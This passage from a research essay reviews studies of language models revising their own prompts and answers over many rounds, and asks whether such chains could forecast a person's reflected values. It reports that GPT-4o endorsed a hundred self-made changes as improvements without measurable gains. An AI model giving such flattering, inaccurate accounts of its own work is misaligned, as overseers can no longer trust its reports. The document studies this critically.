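Despite these limits, the experiment gives strong reason not to measure progress by counting endorsements. In its long run, GPT-4o recorded a hundred changes and confidently explained why each was an improvement. Someone who read only those explanations would think the prompt had become far better. A forecast of Ana's reflection could have the same problem. The model might predict that Ana would be glad of all 300 steps because it tends to describe any change as progress.

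Researchers could guard against this by hiding the order of the versions. They could show a judge Ana's predicted views before and after a step, without saying which came first, and ask which view is better reasoned. They could do the same with volunteers who have taken a real step, using the volunteers' own written answers from before and after. If the volunteers can't tell which answer is the improved one, their earlier claim to have improved deserves less weight.

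None of the models allowed for chance in their own tests. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations and found none that considered whether an apparent difference between two versions might be random variation. The models usually asked each test question once and treated the answer as decisive.

### A series that returns to where it was

One of Gemini-3 Pro's runs shows more directly that a series of approved changes need not progress toward anything. When asked to make itself happier, the model adopted one named character after another. As the Weaver, it described joy in tying threads together. The next version objected that a tapestry is dead because it doesn't grow, and became the Gardener. A later version described the Gardener's responsibility as a burden.

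The run returned to the Weaver and again replaced it with the Gardener. This happened three times in 20 rounds. If each replacement had been an improvement by one consistent standard, the run could not have returned to a rejected character. The wording differed each time, so the later Weavers may have been slightly better than the first. But the pattern looks more like Condorcet's voting cycle, with one model in place of the three voters.

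Each step in that run contained a clear objection to the old character and a reason for the new one. The repetition is visible only in a record of the whole run, so a chain for Ana should regularly compare her predicted views with those from many steps earlier as well as those from the previous step.

### Values that stay the same

Stroganov also found that some values were stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared from the first version in most runs of every model. They were still present after GPT-4o's 101 rounds, although the model usually wrote about accuracy and transparency rather than "honesty". A search of the prompts from the runs without a goal found no language about domination, deception or seeking power.

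This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that repeated revision will quickly destroy a model's stated values. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped the vocabulary of at least one of four basic values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) after it had appeared in an earlier version. Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Its own tests showed no loss of ability, probably because most of its behavior came from training rather than the prompt.

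The stability is less surprising because the model's training never changed during the experiment. Each of Gandhi's pills changes the person who decides whether to take the next one. Here, the same trained model wrote every version, so it could put honesty back whenever a revision left it out. Stroganov asked models about their values without any rewriting, and each of the five ended up closer to its own original answers than to any other model's.

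The experiment measured the wording of the prompts, not whether the models behaved honestly. A prompt could keep the word "honesty" for 101 rounds while the model's conduct got worse, or lose the word without changing the model's conduct. All six models are out of date, and newer ones might stop sooner or judge their changes better. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, found that larger and more capable models had less stable preferences, but the models they tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older still.

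### Settling down without getting better

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model is asked repeatedly to make its answer less biased or less toxic. The requests are general, such as an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, and don't point out particular faults. The model sees the whole conversation so far each time it answers.

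Performance improved and then leveled off, within six rounds on average. On multiple-choice questions, one round was usually enough. Liu and colleagues present this leveling off as desirable, and it is desirable for reducing insults in a chatbot's answers.

The toxicity experiment is much weaker evidence that moral reflection converges. The researchers gave the same instruction in every round, and a toxicity score can't fall below zero, so some leveling off was inevitable. The detailed analysis used one small model, Zephyr-7B, and ran for at most ten rounds.

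Liu and colleagues also interrupted the process with immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and measured how closely the model's internal state resembled states associated with toxic text. The resemblance increased sharply and immediately, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The model seems to have been following the latest instruction, with little lasting effect from the earlier rounds.

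If researchers instructed the model to make Ana wiser at every step of her chain, the forecasts might settle on whatever the model associates with the word "wiser". Researchers could test for this by rewording the instruction. If the endpoint moved when "wiser" became "more thoughtful" or "more consistent", we would learn little about Ana from it.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, examined self-criticism on tasks that included arithmetic and code, where answers can be checked. Three small models each revised their answers ten times, producing 144 sequences. In half of the sequences, the model worked only from its own previous answer, while in the other half it also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

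Without the check, the share of the text that changed in each round fell by 55%, from 0.193 near the beginning to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Although the answers changed less, accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly.

After the outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%. DeVilling concludes that a model can't learn by repeatedly reading its own output and needs contact with something outside itself.

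The design supports only part of this conclusion. The models had instructions to improve their answers without adding new information, except at the outside check. This probably explains part of both the decline in change and the rebound. Also, the main measure counts edited characters, so the rebound could mean that a model corrected a mistake or merely that it added new material.

People can also improve their views without new evidence. Ana might notice on her own that she treats dogs and pigs differently, and she could resolve that contradiction without learning anything new about either. Still, DeVilling's accuracy figures show that asking for improvement doesn't guarantee it, even when the text gradually stops changing.

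GPT-4o's long run kept changing and DeVilling's models mostly settled, but neither reliably produced better answers. Whether a chain of revisions has settled is therefore a poor guide to whether its result is good. The Claude models' discarding of weak drafts looks more useful, but even their later changes produced no net improvement.

### Changing ethical theories in mid-argument

Each step in a chain must also build on the principles Ana accepted in earlier steps. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) report in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* that models switched ethical theories in 55.4 to 57.7% of consecutive reasoning steps. Only about one in six answers relied mainly on the same theory throughout.

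In one experiment, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned through 1,200 moral questions in four steps each. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the step focused on duties, consequences, character, principles nobody could reasonably reject, or rules for mutual advantage. A switch meant that the highest-scoring theory changed.

The model had a different task at each of the four steps, which may explain why its principles seemed to change between them. It had to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at several perspectives and then combine them. Considering intentions naturally leads to talk of character, and considering several perspectives leads to talk of consequences. All three models leaned towards consequences at the third step. These changes therefore don't necessarily mean that a predicted Ana would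 forget her principles every other step.

The leading theory in a step most often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a fairly small change in emphasis could count as a switch. The models were more consistent than chance, since a leader chosen at random at each step would change 80% of the time among five equally common theories and 67% of the time among three.

Drawing on several theories may even help. In a separate test on 100 questions, six OpenAI models agreed with the benchmarks' answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned step by step and could use any theory, but only 53.4% of the time when they were restricted to one. The benchmarks' answers aren't definitive, but good moral thinking often involves more than one kind of consideration.

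The result on persuasion is more worrying. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of pressure to try to change the verdict in each of 40 answers from the models. The verdict changed 88% of the time in answers that switched theories, compared with 68% in those that didn't. Arguments that redescribed the case in terms of consequences produced the clearest difference, succeeding 80% of the time with answers that switched theories and 40% with the others.

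These percentages are rough because they come from only 40 answers. Still, a model whose moral reasoning follows the wording of each prompt could make Ana look more persuadable than she is. After she adopts the principle of equal suffering, the next question may be about her relationships, and the model may start reasoning about loyalty because the word is in the question. The forecast would then include a change of mind caused by the question's wording.

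To detect this, researchers could ask the predicted Ana about the same case in several wordings after each step, some mentioning suffering and others mentioning family. They would need to ask the real Ana too, since a question's wording also affects people's answers.

### What passes down a chain of learners

The mathematical result about chains of learners gives a reason to expect the model's own assumptions to take over a long chain of revisions. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved this result for languages, which change as each generation learns from the last. In the chain they studied, the first learner hears some sentences, guesses which language produced them and speaks that language to the second learner, who does the same for the third.

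Suppose all learners start with the same prior, meaning the same beliefs about how likely each language is. Each learner correctly updates those beliefs on the sentences they hear, then picks a language at random, with probability equal to their belief that it is the right one. After enough generations, the probability that a learner picks a given language equals its prior probability, regardless of which sentences started the chain.

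A chain of forecasts has the same structure if, at each step, the model reads a description of Ana, forms a view of her, and writes the description for the next step. To see the effect in numbers, suppose there are only two types of people. Ties-first people, like Ana, put special ties above equal suffering, and equality-first people do the reverse. Suppose also that nothing in the steps would change anyone's type, so a perfect forecast would leave everyone as they are.

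Each description points to the right type 99% of the time. The model's prior is that 80% of people are equality-first. When a description points to ties-first, the model compares two possibilities:

- Ana is ties-first and the description is right: 0.20 × 0.99 = 0.198.
- Ana is equality-first and the description is wrong: 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008.

It therefore gives ties-first a probability of 0.198/0.206, or about 96%, and chooses that type at the same rate. When a description points to equality-first, the same calculation gives ties-first a probability of about 0.25%.

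With the two cases combined, each step turns a ties-first Ana into an equality-first one 4.8% of the time and makes the opposite change 1.2% of the time. These changes balance when 80% of the predicted people are equality-first, the same share as in the model's prior, because 0.20 × 4.8% equals 0.80 × 1.2%.

| Number of steps | Described as ties-first, if really ties-first | Described as ties-first, if really equality-first |
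|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 9% |
| 50 | 24% | 19% |
| 300 | 20% | 20% |

This model would do very well on a single-step test, getting 95% of ties-first people and 99% of equality-first people right. But by step 50, its description of Ana is nearly the same as its description of someone with the opposite values, and by step 300 it no longer reflects anything about her.

At each step, the model loses a little information about Ana and fills the gap from its prior. Information about Ana enters only at the start, so the model can't recover what it loses. More accurate descriptions slow this process but don't stop it. The difference between the two columns shrinks by about 6% per step, which corresponds to a sensitivity factor of 0.94.

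### When the theorem applies

Griffiths and Kalish found that the result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling. In the example, a model that did this would always treat the description as correct. It would mistake each type for the other equally often, so in the long run it would describe half of all people as ties-first, whatever they were like.

Less reliable descriptions can make this way of choosing much worse. If they point to the right type only 75% of the time, a description of Ana as ties-first no longer outweighs the prior, because 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 is less than 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The model would call everyone equality-first from the first step onward, even though its prior for that type was only 80%.

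How a model chooses therefore matters. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a model samples from its beliefs or decides deterministically. The theorem also fails if the chain can get permanently stuck. For example, if learners never abandoned certain languages after hearing them, the starting point could determine which of those languages the chain settled on.

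*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* reports an experiment on GPT-4 with 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In one task, GPT-4 was told a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The next round used a random age between 1 and that prediction as the current age. The predictions settled after about two rounds, while those for the length of poems took about ten.

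In another task, GPT-4 estimated how often a coin would land heads from the results of ten flips. Each estimate then set the bias of the coin used for the next ten flips. The chains began with coins that landed heads 30, 50 or 70% of the time, but most ended with coins that landed almost always heads or almost always tails. A model's assumptions can evidently push a chain towards extremes as well as towards a bland average. If a model assumed that people care about animals either a great deal or not at all, Ana's moderate concern for pigs might not last many steps.

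These tasks are about ages and coins, which are much simpler than a person's values. Researchers could also keep more information about Ana in the chain than the theorem allows, for example by including her original interview at every step. That information would then never be lost entirely. But once the interview was partly out of date, the model would use its own assumptions about how people like Ana usually change to decide which parts still applied.

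### The telephone game

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested longer chains with ordinary text. A model was told to rephrase a text written by a person, take inspiration from it or continue it. It then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, and this was repeated 50 times in a row. The experiment used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination.

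Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. In most cases, texts late in the chains differed from texts after one round in ways the first round didn't reveal. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine rounds Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Someone who used a single-round test to choose the less toxic model for a long chain would have picked the wrong one.

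The pull towards a common result was strongest when the model had the most freedom. It was greatest when the model continued a text, smaller when it took inspiration from one, and smallest when it rephrased one. Ana's steps also differ in how much freedom they give the model. Telling it that she learns a particular fact about pigs leaves it fairly little, whereas asking how she would repair a contradiction leaves it a lot. The model's own tendencies may therefore have the most influence at the steps where her values are most likely to change.

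Perez and colleagues measured the pull by plotting each text's final score against its starting score and fitting a line. If texts that start one point apart also end one point apart on average, the slope is 1 and there is no pull. If they end 0.2 points apart, the slope is 0.2 and the strength of the pull is 0.8. The texts move toward the score at which the line predicts no change.

By this definition, every combination of model, task and measure showed some pull. The definition is easy to meet, since any slope between −1 and 1 qualifies, and random variation in the starting texts can lower a slope by itself. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to make texts shorter, while Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini made them longer. All the models started from the same texts, so the models must have caused the difference.

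The same method would work on forecasts of values. Researchers could take a few hundred people with varied views on animals, run a 50-step chain for each and plot the predicted endpoints against the starting views. A slope near zero would mean either that reflection brings everyone to one view or that the forecasts lost information about each person along the way. If each model predicted a single view for everyone but that view differed between models, at most one model could be right. Agreement between models would be less conclusive, because they learn from much of the same text and may drift toward the same view.

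Stroganov's study gives a small hint of what such a test might find. The values in a model's final prompts had an average overlap of 0.59 across its own runs and 0.48 with those of other models. The difference is modest, and every run began with an empty prompt, so the study could not show whether models lose the values of a person they start from.

### Adding fresh human input

The obvious remedy is to keep bringing in information from outside the chain. In the example with two types of people, suppose researchers could learn Ana's true type every ten steps and correct the description. The chance of describing her wrongly would rise to 37% just before each correction and then return to zero. With a correction every five steps, it would reach only 21%. These limits would hold however long the chain became.

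*Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) shows that outside information can have a lasting effect in chains of learners. Perfors and Navarro dropped Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that learners can infer nothing about which language is likely from the things people talk about. If each learner also sees a fair sample of the world, and that sample makes some languages more plausible than others, the chain comes to reflect the world as well as the prior.

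An experiment tested this with people who learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. The people were arranged in chains of 20, and each learned from the answers of the person before. The words came to distinguish the squares mainly by size when the squares fell into a small group and a large group, and mainly by shade when they fell into a dark group and a light group. These results fit the theory, though there were only two chains for each arrangement.

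New information helps only with the questions it bears on. New facts about farms could keep a forecast of Ana's beliefs about pigs accurate for hundreds of steps. But they would not show whether she puts special ties above equal suffering, so on that question the forecast could still come to reflect the model's prior instead of her values.

To keep describing Ana, the chain needs information from her, which she can supply only for the steps she has taken. If researchers correct the forecast at step 50 to match today's Ana, they will remove the model's distortions but also any real change that reflection would have brought. If they consult other people who resemble the predicted Ana, the chain will gradually shift to describing those people. Human input can therefore keep the first few steps about Ana, but in later steps it mostly changes whose assumptions replace hers.

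Researchers could at least measure how quickly a model's assumptions replace a person's views by running a chain of steps in which nothing happens. They would start with descriptions drawn from interviews with real people. At each step, they would tell the model that a day has passed in which the person learned nothing new and didn't think about the subject, then ask it to update the description. Any steady change must come from the model, and people who start far apart should stay far apart. If a model's description of a person became unrecognizable after 50 empty days, the model would be unfit to forecast that person's views after 50 days of reflection. Passing would be weaker evidence, because the telephone-game experiments suggest that a model's assumptions have more influence when it has more freedom than an empty day allows.
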